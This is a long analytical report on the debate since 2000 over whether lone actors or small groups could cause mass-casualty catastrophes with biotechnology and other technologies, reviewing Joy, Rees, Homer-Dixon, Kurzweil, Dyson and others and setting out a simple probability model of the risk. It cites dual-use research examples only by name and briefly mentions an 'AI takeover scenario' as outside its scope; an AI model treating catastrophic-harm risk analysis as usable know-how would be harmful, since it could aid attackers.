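# Can a few people cause a catastrophe with advanced technology? The debate of the 2000s and its record since

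## What was in dispute, and why it arose around 2000

Around 2000, technologists, scientists and security officials began to argue in earnest over whether a few people without a state's backing can cause a catastrophe, and whether new technology makes that more likely. Until then, most discussion of mass killing had been about governments, because governments had the weapons for it. Some writers now expected biotechnology, and perhaps other fields, to enable small groups or even individuals to cause destruction on that scale. Others thought the danger was overstated.

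The two questions can have different answers. Technology might lower the obstacles year after year and still leave them too high for anyone outside a government. A small group might also do enormous damage without any recent invention, for example by stealing a nuclear weapon.

### Terms

A *non-state actor* is a person or group acting without a government's authority or resources. The legal definition in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such actors, is an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The lawyers Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) pointed out in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that this wording covers ordinary companies, such as one that transports chemical weapons without the required government authorisation. It would probably also cover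 a militant group that a government secretly supplies. But such a group has a state's resources, so its success would be little evidence of what people can do without a state.

A *lone actor* is one person, or a cell of two or three, planning without an organisation behind them. Craciunas and Muro (2025) report that terrorism scholars have no universally agreed definition, and they quote one that admits only an individual acting alone. The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project chose a broader definition in *The Definitional Workshop on Lone-Actor Terrorism*: a single perpetrator or small cell, perhaps inspired by others, but without their direct support or direction. It also requires that the attacker want to influence a wider audience. That condition suits most terrorism, but not some of the people who worried the British astronomer Martin Rees, one of the best-known voices in the debate.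 *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (*Physics Today*, 2006) reports a lecture that year in which Rees described people with the mentality of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses, and warned that "just one could be too many". An arsonist may have no audience in mind, so "lone actor" is best used to describe how many people are involved, whatever their motives.

A *capable actor* is someone with the skill, resources and opportunity to do catastrophic harm, whether or not they want to. A virologist with a well-equipped laboratory and no wish to hurt anyone might be one.

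*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Older texts, such as Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), use NBC, which leaves out the radiological kind. Many documents speak instead of "weapons of mass destruction", a phrase that Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst treat with some care because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ greatly in their nature and in the law that governs them. These weapons also differ in their relevance to this dispute. The US Congress gave the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism a mandate covering the whole CBRN range, but the commissioners decided early on to limit their report, *World at Risk* (2008), to biological and nuclear weapons, because those two could kill the most people.

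*Dual use* describes knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In export law it usually refers to goods with civilian and non-civilian applications. In biology it also covers methods and published findings, and the bioethicist Søren Holm (2017), in *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”*, thought that many and perhaps most biotechnologies qualify. Dual use matters here because it makes dangerous work harder for an outsider to recognize. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article written jointly with the psychologist Steven Pinker, contrasted the elaborate and conspicuous equipment that a nuclear weapon requires with the small-scale, dual-use technology of biology. An inspector who finds equipment for making weapons-grade nuclear material has grounds for alarm, but finding a biology laboratory does not by itself suggest a harmful purpose.

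### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Writers on the subject set the bar at very different heights, and some apparent disagreements about likelihood are partly disagreements about the bar.

Rees made his prediction as a bet on the Long Bets website. He predicted that one act of bioterror or *bioerror*, his word for a biological disaster caused by accident, would claim a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin before 2021. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for a stake of $400. The terms count victims who need hospital treatment as casualties, so an event could meet them while killing far fewer than a million people. They exclude natural pandemics and deaths that the pathogen causes only indirectly. When the bet fell due, Rees and Pinker put off settling it because they could not rule out a laboratory leak as the origin of Covid-19.

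The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used larger numbers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), they counted an event that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion. They left the range in between vague because they saw no need, at that stage, for an exact cut-off. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, took the upper figures as the threshold, which would exclude an event that kills a million people, although the editors' own wording leaves that case undecided. Bostrom and Ćirković also defined a more serious class, *existential risk*, which covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life open to humanity.

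Holm used a still higher bar for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, taken from a 2016 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies such risks. That meant about 750 million deaths out of the 7.5 billion people alive when Holm wrote. Holm reckoned that an attack would have to be about twice as deadly as the 1918 influenza pandemic to qualify, and that one causing a million deaths, though easily the worst terrorist attack in history, would fall short by three orders of magnitude. The Global Challenges Foundation's *components of global catastrophic risks*, however, gives the tenth only as a definition that people have sometimes used, and includes those seriously harmed as well as those killed.

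Someone who thinks a small group could well cause a million casualties does not contradict someone who thinks no small group will kill a tenth of the world's population, and the two may agree on every fact. In this report, *catastrophic harm* means deaths in the millions or more, unless an author sets another threshold. That is far above the toll of most terrorist attacks and well below human extinction.

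### Questions that lie close by

War between states is a separate subject, though it has killed far more people. Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list of past catastrophes with more than 10 million deaths includes the two world wars, the Nazi genocides, the Taiping Rebellion, several famines and the great plagues, but nothing done by a handful of people acting alone. States matter here mainly as a source of such weapons. The commission of 2008 argued that as more countries acquire them, the chance grows that thieves will get at a badly guarded stock.

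Ordinary terrorism is smaller in scale than the catastrophes in dispute. Holm (2017) put its toll at hundreds of deaths a month. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and it would take more than 300 attacks of that size to reach a million deaths. Ordinary terrorism can also differ in purpose. *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002) defines terrorism as "premeditated, politically motivated violence perpetrated against innocents". A person who wanted to destroy civilisation for private reasons, or for no reason anyone else could follow, would fall outside that definition but within the dispute about small groups. Evidence about ordinary terrorists, who have been studied far more, therefore needs to be applied to this dispute with some care.

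Another fear was that machines might act against people on their own. Joy's essay mixed this fear with that of malicious individuals, with some passages about robots displacing human beings and others about people misusing new technology. Holm separated the two, describing an "AI takeover scenario" in which the malevolent agent is no longer human. The question about small groups covers AI systems that help somebody carry out an attack, but not those that do harm without anyone directing them.

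Accidents are harder to classify. Rees grouped error with terror because a careless researcher, like a hostile one, might harm millions without any government intending it. But an accident needs no motive, so anyone who handles dangerous things could cause one. Fewer people might cause deliberate harm, since they must also wish to do it.

### From states to individuals

The worry is older than 2000. Holm found that writers had made much the same argument about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and even about growing unmodified bacteria. But around the turn of the century, several things happened within a few years of each other.

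- **1995:** Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, release the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway.
- **2000:** Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, publishes his essay in *Wired* magazine in April.
- **2001:** Scientists publish a result on the mousepox virus that others soon cite as open to misuse. On September 11 al-Qaeda attacks the United States, and in the following weeks letters containing anthrax kill five people there.
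- **2002:** Scientists publish the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus.
- **2003:** Rees's book *Our Final Century* appears.
- **2005:** Scientists publish their reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.
- **2008:** The US commission on weapons of mass destruction reports in December.

Before these events, people asking who might kill millions had a fairly simple reason to consider only states. Joy wrote that building a nuclear weapon had required raw materials that were effectively unobtainable and information that governments protected, while chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. The main treaties reflected this focus on states. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, the biological weapons convention of 1972 and the chemical weapons convention of 1993 are all agreements between states. Joy argued that the coming technologies would need neither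 rare materials nor large facilities, and he coined the term *knowledge-enabled mass destruction* for what might follow.

The attacks challenged different parts of the old assumption. In Tokyo a private organisation had made a chemical weapon and used it on commuters. The September 11 hijackers used airliners instead, but they showed that a group without a country of its own would try to kill thousands of civilians in a morning. Neither attack killed anywhere near a million people. The scientific results mattered because researchers published them openly, so knowledge with a possible military use was now appearing in journals that anyone could read. Holm observed that the mousepox, poliovirus and 1918 influenza papers became stock examples in bioethics.

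Official language changed quickly. In his introduction to the 2002 National Security Strategy, President Bush wrote that enemies had once needed great armies and great industrial capabilities to endanger America, but "shadowy networks of individuals" could now do so for less than the price of a tank. The strategy also ranked the threat from conventional military forces below a newer one, "catastrophic technologies in the hands of the embittered few". Bush also wrote that weak states, such as Afghanistan, could be as dangerous as strong ones, because terrorist networks could take root inside them.

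In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, the governments that took part in the Council's meetings recognised that neither the weapons treaties nor the agreements on terrorism dealt adequately with terrorist groups that wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under the resolution, every state must refuse support to non-state actors who seek these weapons, prohibit their efforts in domestic law, and account for and guard the relevant materials. The Council had used its binding powers to make general rules of this kind only once before, in a resolution passed just after the September 11 attacks. India and others objected to the Council's fifteen members legislating for all other states. Several speakers would have preferred a negotiated treaty, though participants recognised that one could take years.

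In 2008 the commission wrote that people "without access to an industrial base" were able to develop or acquire weapons of tremendous destructive power. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government, which has territory and a population to lose, but the commissioners concluded that traditional deterrence would not work on terrorists because they have no national base to defend. They judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. They gave no death toll in that forecast. When they described what such weapons might do in the wrong hands, they spoke of thousands killed, far fewer than the million in Rees's wager.

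## How the claim was made, and the first replies

The commissioners of 2008 officially stated a claim that several writers had been making since the start of the decade. The writers disagreed about who would cause the harm and what form it would take, and a measure that stops one kind of person they feared may not stop another.

### Joy and self-replication

Joy came to the subject through a book about people merging with machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he met at a conference in the autumn of 1998, gave him part of it before publication. The book quoted a long passage warning of a future under machine control, and revealed only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. The passage reminded Joy of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist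 goes mad after his family is murdered and makes a plague in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote. The remark fairly describes the kind of person he feared, someone clever and solitary who knows biology.

Joy argued that such a person would need little besides knowledge, and that the thing he made would copy itself. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can become many. His argument needs both conditions, because the damage from a weapon that doesn't spread is limited by how much one person can make, and if only a national programme can make a weapon that spreads, the danger stays with governments. Joy also worried that companies were developing genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and meant to sell the results, whereas government laboratories had developed nuclear,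 biological and chemical weapons, largely for military use.

Joy thought the harm could extend to human extinction, even without a hostile person. "Gray goo", the nickname for self-copying machines that consume the living world, could begin with a laboratory accident. He wanted to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and saw no alternative because he did not trust defences. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He wrote that defences against genetic engineering faced similar difficulties but gave no example, and it is hard to see how a vaccine, or a network of clinics watching for outbreaks, would be as dangerous as a plague.

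Nanotechnology has turned out to be the weakest part of Joy's case. He had doubted it for much of the 1990s, after physicists persuaded him that it would not work any time soon, but he changed his mind in the summer of 1999 when he heard that molecular electronics had become practical. He then thought that the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen in that time. His argument about genetic engineering did not depend on such a breakthrough, because living organisms already copy themselves.

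### After September 11

Joy wrote about what an attacker might make, while the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon also considered the society under attack. In *The Rise of Complex Terrorism* (*Foreign Policy*, 2002), he wrote that small groups were gaining destructive power and rich societies were becoming easier to hurt, and that each trend made the other worse. He attributed the growth in destructive power to better weapons, better communications and the abundance of ordinary machinery that people can use for violence, as the hijackers had done with airliners.

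Homer-Dixon traced the vulnerability to efficiency. Firms link their operations closely and gather expensive equipment and skilled people in a few places because this saves money. He compared the result to drivers tailgating on a freeway, where one mistake can pile up a whole line of cars. In a network with short links and little spare capacity, a local failure spreads, and a small shock may do disproportionate damage. In his account, an attacker has to understand these systems, because undamaged parts of the network could usually take over the load after a random strike.

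Homer-Dixon judged disruptions of this sort both more likely and "ultimately deadlier" than nuclear or biological attacks that might kill tens of thousands. His evidence does not support the claim about deaths, because his main figure measures economic loss. By his own account, the September 11 attacks caused remarkably little direct disruption to the American financial system, because many firms had prepared backup sites and the NASDAQ exchange kept its data centres in other states. He thought the larger effect was psychological, since frightened consumers spend less. He estimated that the worldwide cost in lost growth and share value could exceed a trillion dollars, over a million times what the attack had cost to carry out. How much of that loss the hijackers caused is uncertain, since the American economy had been in recession since March 2001.

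He thought governments could do little about the rising capacity for violence without wrecking other parts of the economy. He wanted them to reduce vulnerability instead, by loosening the links between systems, holding larger stocks, dispersing valuable assets and installing "circuit breakers", like the rule that halts trading on the New York Stock Exchange when prices fall too far. These measures reduce efficiency, but they can help even if nobody knows who the attacker is, or whether there is one. A power grid that can withstand sabotage, for example, will often withstand a storm as well.

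The journalist Robert Wright was more interested in motive. He wrote a series on terrorism for the online magazine *Slate* in September 2002. *Slate presents its "Real War on Terrorism"* (2002), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, lists among his propositions that ever smaller groups of intensely motivated people would be able to kill ever larger numbers. In *Will Globalization make Hatred More Lethal?* (*The Wilson Quarterly*, 2006), he called this "the growing lethality of hatred", meaning that a given amount of hatred could now produce more deaths. He feared clusters of hateful people, radical Muslims at the time but perhaps others later, who could cause "thousands, even millions, of deaths" without the machinery of a state. The tools for making biological weapons were spreading through industry and universities as biotechnology grew, and governments had not regulated weapons-grade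 nuclear material tightly enough to stop it spreading. The internet helped such groups stay scattered until they were ready to act. It might also add to the hatred, through cheap recruiting videos and online circles of like-minded people.

If the number of deaths depends on hatred as well as on technology, governments can work on either. Wright wanted international inspectors to police nuclear materials and biotechnology facilities, and Americans to ask why so many people disliked their country. In *Two Years Later, a Thousand Years Ago*, an article for *The New York Times*, Wright (2003) argued that antipathy was now a third variable in the old trade-off between security and liberty. With less hatred in the world, a country could be equally safe while monitoring its citizens less.

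That is a sensible account of movements that recruit from widespread resentment. It is less help against a person whose grievance no foreign policy could address. Wright conceded in 2006 that policy might not be enough, because he thought hatred was a moral and even a spiritual problem. He also wrote that technology let terrorists operate with less and less state support. September 11 was poor evidence of that, since al-Qaeda had a refuge in Afghanistan under the Taliban.

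Rees reduced the group to a single person, who might not hate anyone in particular. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an essay that appeared just before his book, Rees (2003) imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", so that one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everybody. He doubted that the world would ever get there, because this situation might be as unstable as a very high house of cards. But he expected that millions of people would become able to trigger events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks up to then. He thought the psychological and economic damage might go much further, as people realised that nobody could prevent a repetition.

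His best-known line, that one such loner could be one too many, can refer to very different levels of harm. In the essay it might mean a few thousand deaths and a lasting panic, whereas his wager was about a million casualties. Readers who quote the line as a prediction of mass death are choosing the more extreme meaning.

In the lecture published as *Dark Material* (2006), Rees predicted that "the global village will have its global village idiots", some of whom would be scientifically proficient. He warned against assuming that a technical education makes people balanced, citing the Raelians and Heaven's Gate, cults whose followers considered themselves scientific. He thought disaffected loners had always existed, but that each now had more "leverage". He expected millions of people to have access to the techniques for a biological or cyber attack, and a closely connected world to amplify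 whatever any of them did.

Rees had no remedy that he thought sufficient. In Vision's interview *Our Fragile Future*, he hoped for a society with fewer disaffected people and expected rules against dangerous applications of science to be very hard to enforce worldwide. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, reported that he also urged people to narrow the gap between rich and poor and to tolerate surveillance of a kind once found only in police states, and criticized him for offering little else. By 2006 Rees doubted that even very intrusive surveillance would eliminate the risk. Yet, in sharp contrast to Joy, he called it naive to hold back the underlying science, because a typical discovery is dual-use and scientists cannot foresee its applications.

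Sir Crispin Tickell, reviewing the same book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense". He may well have been right about humanity as a whole, but Rees was writing about exceptions. If one person is enough to cause a catastrophe, the good sense of nearly everybody else is not much help.

### A would-be tyrant and a one-man war

The central figure of *Annihilation from Within* (2006), by the former senior Pentagon official Fred Iklé, is an aspiring dictator who uses nuclear weapons against his own country's government in order to replace it. Iklé described men of this type as uniquely determined, ruthless and cunning. He argued that they get their chance because technology advances quickly and politics does not. "Science and the political order," he wrote, "have been marching to different drummers", a line that the historian Walter Laqueur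 treated as the book's central point in *Will science empower evildoers to destroy us?* Iklé's main example was nuclear proliferation. In Columbia University Press' *An Interview with Fred Iklé*, he recalled that eleven American presidents, from Truman to George W. Bush, had tried to prevent it.

The harm in this version is the loss of a country's government and constitution, along with the people the bombs would kill. Iklé therefore wanted better sensors for finding nuclear bombs and an emergency plan for keeping the government going. *Event Horizon*, Leiken's (2007) review of the book, reports that the proposals included a way to replace members of the House of Representatives quickly after an attack, with state governors appointing senators. Leiken also concluded that agents inside a conspiracy can stop it, but that some of the conspirators escape if the police move too early.

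Leiken wondered whether the plot borrowed too much from Lenin to be convincing as a present threat, though he then named an Islamist party that tried to place its members inside governments. Another difficulty is that Iklé's tyrant needs followers as well as nuclear explosive material, which only states have ever produced. His success would show that somebody had guarded a stockpile badly, but it would be much weaker evidence that technology had made individuals powerful.

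In *Brave New War* (2007), the security writer John Robb returned to the networks Homer-Dixon had described, but considered an attack by one person. Glenn Reynolds, who reviewed the book for City Journal, reported Robb's conclusion that an individual might in the foreseeable future declare war on the world and win. The individual is powerful mostly because the systems around him are weak. Companies that run telecommunications, transport and food distribution have cut spare capacity to save money, so the loss of a few important points can cause widespread disruption. Robb preferred to make these systems resilient, with power and food produced closer to the people who use them. He doubted that security around vulnerable systems would help for long.

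Reynolds agreed about the fragility but thought Robb might have overstated the damage. He pointed out that air forces had been trying to disrupt enemy systems for nearly a century and had always found it harder than they expected, because the other side repairs and reroutes. If a state whose bombers can return the next night struggles to bring a country down this way, a lone saboteur pursued by the police is unlikely to win, however winning is defined.

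### Why the differences matter

Many writers gave similar warnings, but evidence for one often doesn't support another. Reynolds mentions the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which left 40 million Americans without power for hours or days. Homer-Dixon and Robb could fairly cite it as a sign of how tightly modern systems are linked. It doesn't support the idea that one person can kill millions, since engineers restored the supply and ordinary life resumed. A much longer failure would be far more dangerous, but neither Homer-Dixon nor Robb showed how a small group could keep a large system down for months.

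An infection, by contrast, spreads from person to person through ordinary contact, so the final toll may have little to do with how much effort the attacker put in. Joy, Wright and Rees all named biotechnology among their fears. It is the part of their case that bears most directly on deaths in the millions, but also the part where the attacker needs the most skill.

Whether the attacker is a madman or a strategist affects whether anyone could stop the attack. Iklé's tyrant needs a country left to rule, which limits what he will destroy, and he depends on followers, any of whom may expose him. Rees's loner has no such limits and no accomplice to expose him, but he also has nobody to help with the parts of the attack he cannot do himself. Other things being equal, the attacker who is hardest for the police to catch is therefore also the least likely to succeed. Much of the dispute is about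 whether technology is making that help unnecessary.

Joy and Rees counted accidents among the dangers, whereas Homer-Dixon, Wright, Iklé and Robb were writing about people who mean harm (though Homer-Dixon's sturdier networks would survive some accidents too). Stricter laboratory safety would prevent a laboratory accident, but it would do much less about a hostile scientist who knows the rules and intends to break them. Neither Wright's attention to grievances nor informers of the kind Leiken had in mind would prevent such an accident.

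### Can society act as a brake?

The best-known early replies all responded to Joy. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had written together about the social side of information technology, accused him of tunnel vision in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They thought he had followed a few technologies forward and left out everything around them. They gave the example of R. M. Langer, a physicist who predicted in 1940 that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Cost, protest, regulation and unforeseen technical problems had all limited construction. Brown and Duguid argued that technology and society shape each other, so nobody can predict the future from the technology alone.

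Biotechnology was their main case from recent years. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but then consumers, regulators and protesters stopped many of them. The firm that licensed StarLink, an engineered corn, made less than $1 million from it and faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up where it was not allowed. This is good evidence that society can restrain a company. A company needs customers, permits and investors, which gives the people who can withhold those things power over it, but somebody making a weapon in private needs none of them.

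Brown and Duguid addressed Joy's worry more directly when they discussed laboratories. They argued that modern researchers compete and collaborate so much that they constantly monitor each other's work, which makes a secret release harder, helps investigators trace one, and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. In a footnote they made an exception for people who cut themselves off from social networks, as Kaczynski had. Such people "can pose a significant threat", they wrote, though hardly to society as a whole. The exception therefore covers the man Joy's argument had started from. Belonging to a network does not always prevent an attack either. American investigators eventually concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

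They also denied that replication is ever fully independent. Anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, and people can change the environment, as they have done with sanitation, health codes and the reporting of infectious disease. They argued that artificial replicators would be fragile at first and easy to contain, and that even a natural virus does badly if it is too efficient, because it kills its hosts. The point about artificial replicators seems right. The point about viruses concerns how long a virus lasts, not how many people it kills, and one that died out after killing several million people would still have been a catastrophe.

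Much of the disagreement here is about how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Brown and Duguid were arguing against annihilation, and they accepted that people might do one another savage damage short of it. Their reply therefore leaves open most of what this report counts as catastrophic harm. Their warning about exaggeration, however, applies at any level of harm. Thomas Malthus predicted that population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. Population grew about sixfold and food kept pace, but his arithmetic had by then helped to justify harsh laws against the poor. Brown and Duguid feared that inflated threats might likewise help to justify restrictions on civil liberties.

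Technological predictions often fail, but no one can tell from that which ones will, and their own forecasts had mixed results. They were right that nanotechnology had no clear route from computer simulation to working devices. They also thought machines were far from being able to converse fluently, which language models can now do.

### Can defence keep up?

Kurzweil agreed with much of Joy's case. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics, who he thought underestimated technologies that improve exponentially. He thought that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he opposed giving up whole fields of research, because sick people were waiting for treatments and the same work produced both the benefits and the dangers. He also thought a broad ban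 would drive research underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation, and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

That last step is doubtful. Joy worried that a huge commercial industry was producing and spreading the knowledge. An underground group would have to do without most of that industry's money, suppliers and trained people, so it might well advance much more slowly. A ban could still be a bad idea for Kurzweil's other reasons, though he did support narrow bans, such as one on building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

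For the rest, Kurzweil relied on regulation, computer-assisted surveillance and, above all, defensive technology. His test case was the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Instead, an "immune system" of countermeasures developed, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill, but thought it strengthened his argument. He reasoned that because viruses are seldom deadly, more people are willing to release them and everyone else is fairly relaxed about defence. He expected the response to a lethal threat to be far more intense.

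An intense response can still come too late. Programmers can write a repair and send it to millions of computers within days, but scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than any before them, yet more than a million people had died of the disease before the first large vaccination campaigns began. Kurzweil's percentage also doesn't reflect how much harm each failure could do. A computer network can absorb regular small failures, but even one failure to stop a highly lethal pathogen might be too many. He also admitted that an important safeguard, Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", had no equivalent in biology. It would require a machine to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, whereas an organism carries its instructions with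 it.

In *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (The Kurzweil Library, 2003), Kurzweil predicted that defensive technologies "will grow along with the dangers". He also called the contest a race, which implies that the defenders could lose. In his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (The Kurzweil Library), he wanted society to give its highest priority to keeping defences one or more steps ahead. Commercial research pays for many of the tools an attacker might use, but few customers would naturally buy a defence against an event that may never happen, and Kurzweil did not explain who would fund it year after year.

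### What restraint costs

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, and published his side two years later in The New York Review of Books. The organisers had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting, so he may have put his case more strongly than he otherwise would have. He thought biotechnology would be as dangerous in the twenty-first century as nuclear technology had been in the twentieth, but he opposed what he called the precautionary view, which forbids anything that carries a risk of major disaster, whatever good it might do. Dyson wanted people to weigh the risks against the benefits and to count lost freedom as a harm. Kevin Finneran's *Weapons and Hope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) summed up his advice as going ahead and dealing with dangers when they emerge.

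Dyson's strongest example was gene-splicing. In the mid-1970s two leading biologists, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg, called for a halt to experiments that joined pieces of DNA from different organisms. Biologists around the world stopped for ten months while they worked out guidelines. These set levels of containment for risky experiments and banned the most dangerous ones. Dyson reported that no serious health hazard had arisen in the 25 years since.

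The moratorium was a success for restraint, as Dyson said. He differed from Joy mainly over who should impose restraint, because he trusted scientists to regulate themselves and did not trust national or international authorities to censor them. But the biologists who joined the moratorium wanted to be safe, and it would not have stopped someone who wanted to cause an epidemic. Rees thought in 2006 that a voluntary halt had become harder to arrange even among well-meaning people, because there were more scientists and more commercial competition.

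Dyson's other example was President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme. The biologist Matthew Meselson had persuaded Henry Kissinger, who persuaded Nixon, that the weapons endangered the United States more than any enemy, partly because terrorists might get hold of them. Joy had used the same decision as a model for what he wanted. Dyson drew a more cautious lesson, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed in 1972 and then broke it on a large scale until 1991. He still thought the treaty worth having because it gives other countries legal grounds for complaint and preventive action, although a legal complaint means little to a person acting alone.

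Dyson ended with the poet John Milton, who in 1644 urged the English Parliament not to require a licence for printing. Milton agreed that books could do great harm, but he wanted the authorities to punish bad ones "thereafter", once they had appeared. Dyson proposed replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument. He knew the comparison might look weak, so he pointed out that seventeenth-century books had helped to stir up religious wars and that their effects, too, were irreversible. However, acting only afterwards means accepting the damage once, and an attacker who expects to die has no punishment to fear. Dyson did not say how large a first disaster would be too large to risk.

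## The argument, premise by premise

Joy, Wright, Rees and the others feared different attackers and different weapons, but most of their warnings follow the same outline:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Technology raises the harm that one of them can do.
3. Technology raises the number of people able to do it.
4. Defences do not keep pace.
5. So a catastrophe becomes likely.

Later writers made the same basic argument about other technologies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied it to artificial intelligence, warning that when many people have access to something dangerous, "it only takes one individual" to cause devastation.

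The premise about motive is the easiest to accept and the least studied. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* lists apocalyptic belief, fatalism about the environment and a wish to end all suffering as reasons terrorists might want to destroy humanity. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that writers on existential risk had described the dangerous tools at length but neglected the people who might use them, although a tool does nothing until somebody uses it, through "error or terror". Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, concluded that several violent groups had shown interest in harm on that scale but that their ambition far exceeded their capability. The history of terrorism therefore supports the claim about motive much better than the claim about ability.

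The harm one person can do and the number of people able to do it can rise separately. The hydrogen bomb greatly increased the destruction a president could order, but it gave nobody outside a government the same power. If an old weapon became cheap, more people could use it, but each person could do no more damage with it than before. Joy's fears about biotechnology depended on the harm and the number of people rising together.

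The argument also assumes that defences will not keep pace with the threat. Vaccines, policing and laboratory security can improve every year and still fall behind if the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grows faster. The conclusion does not follow without this premise, which is why Kurzweil could accept much of Joy's essay and still oppose giving up the research.

### The argument in symbols

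A short formula makes it easier to see what each premise contributes:

**Expected yearly harm = N × p × s × D**

N is the number of capable actors, p is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage, in deaths, if it does. If some people want mass harm, p is above zero. Technology raises N and D. Defences can lower any of the four numbers, but the pessimists think defences will not lower them fast enough.

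Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people are capable, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, that one try in a hundred succeeds, and that a success kills a million people. The expected harm is then 1,000 deaths a year, though nearly every year would have none. There would be a try about once a decade and a success about once in a thousand years.

Rees's remark about one person being too many concerns a different quantity, the chance that *somebody* tries. If each person has a chance p of trying, each has a chance 1 − p of doing nothing. To find the chance that all N of them do nothing, multiply 1 − p by itself N times. The chance of at least one try is whatever remains:

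**1 − (1 − p)^N**

With p at one in a million a year, the results are:

| Capable actors (N) | At least one try in a year | At least one try in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The chance rises almost in proportion to N while it is small, then levels off because it cannot exceed 100%. Bostrom made the general point in a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that as the number of people who can each act alone increases, the chance that at least one of them will act approaches 100%. He applied this to scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous secret as well as to attackers.

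The 63% figure is the yearly chance that at least one of a million capable people tries to cause a catastrophe. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the yearly chance of at least one success is about 1%. People who quote 63% as the risk of catastrophe have left out s, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The physician John Sotos used the same arithmetic to calculate a waiting time. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) assumed that a fixed number of people could each end civilisation, and that each had the same small chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of ending within about 0.7 / (number of people × yearly chance per person) years. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) calculated this time as 231 years for 3,000 molecular biologists who each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance, and 23 years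 for 30,000. His yearly chance is the chance of bringing civilisation down, so it combines p and s, and any comparison with the table has to allow for that.

Sotos also calculated that if the number of capable people grows by only 1% a year, a median of 600 years shortens to about 190. A small yearly risk is therefore less comforting if technology is steadily adding to that number, though the calculation assumes that defences add nothing in the meantime.

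### Why a small number settles little

The risk depends on how likely each capable person is to try, as well as on how many capable people there are. If ten people each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is 9.6%. The chance is about the same for 100,000 people at one in a million each, but only 0.1% for a million people at one in a billion each.

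One exceptional person can add more to the risk than everyone else combined. If one of those 3,000 biologists had a yearly chance of 15%, the median would fall from 231 years to about four. In his earlier paper, Sotos considered the extreme case of someone who acquires the skill in order to use it. That person's chance is 100%, so the number of other capable people makes no difference.

Nuclear weapons are a real case of a small N. Sotos counted only people who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a scale that would end civilisation, and found about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Few people are reassured that the number is so small. Bostrom observed that a handful of actors able to launch a first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million in their position would choose to. The arithmetic is correct, but the leaders of nuclear states are not a random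 sample of humanity, and they face pressures that nobody else does.

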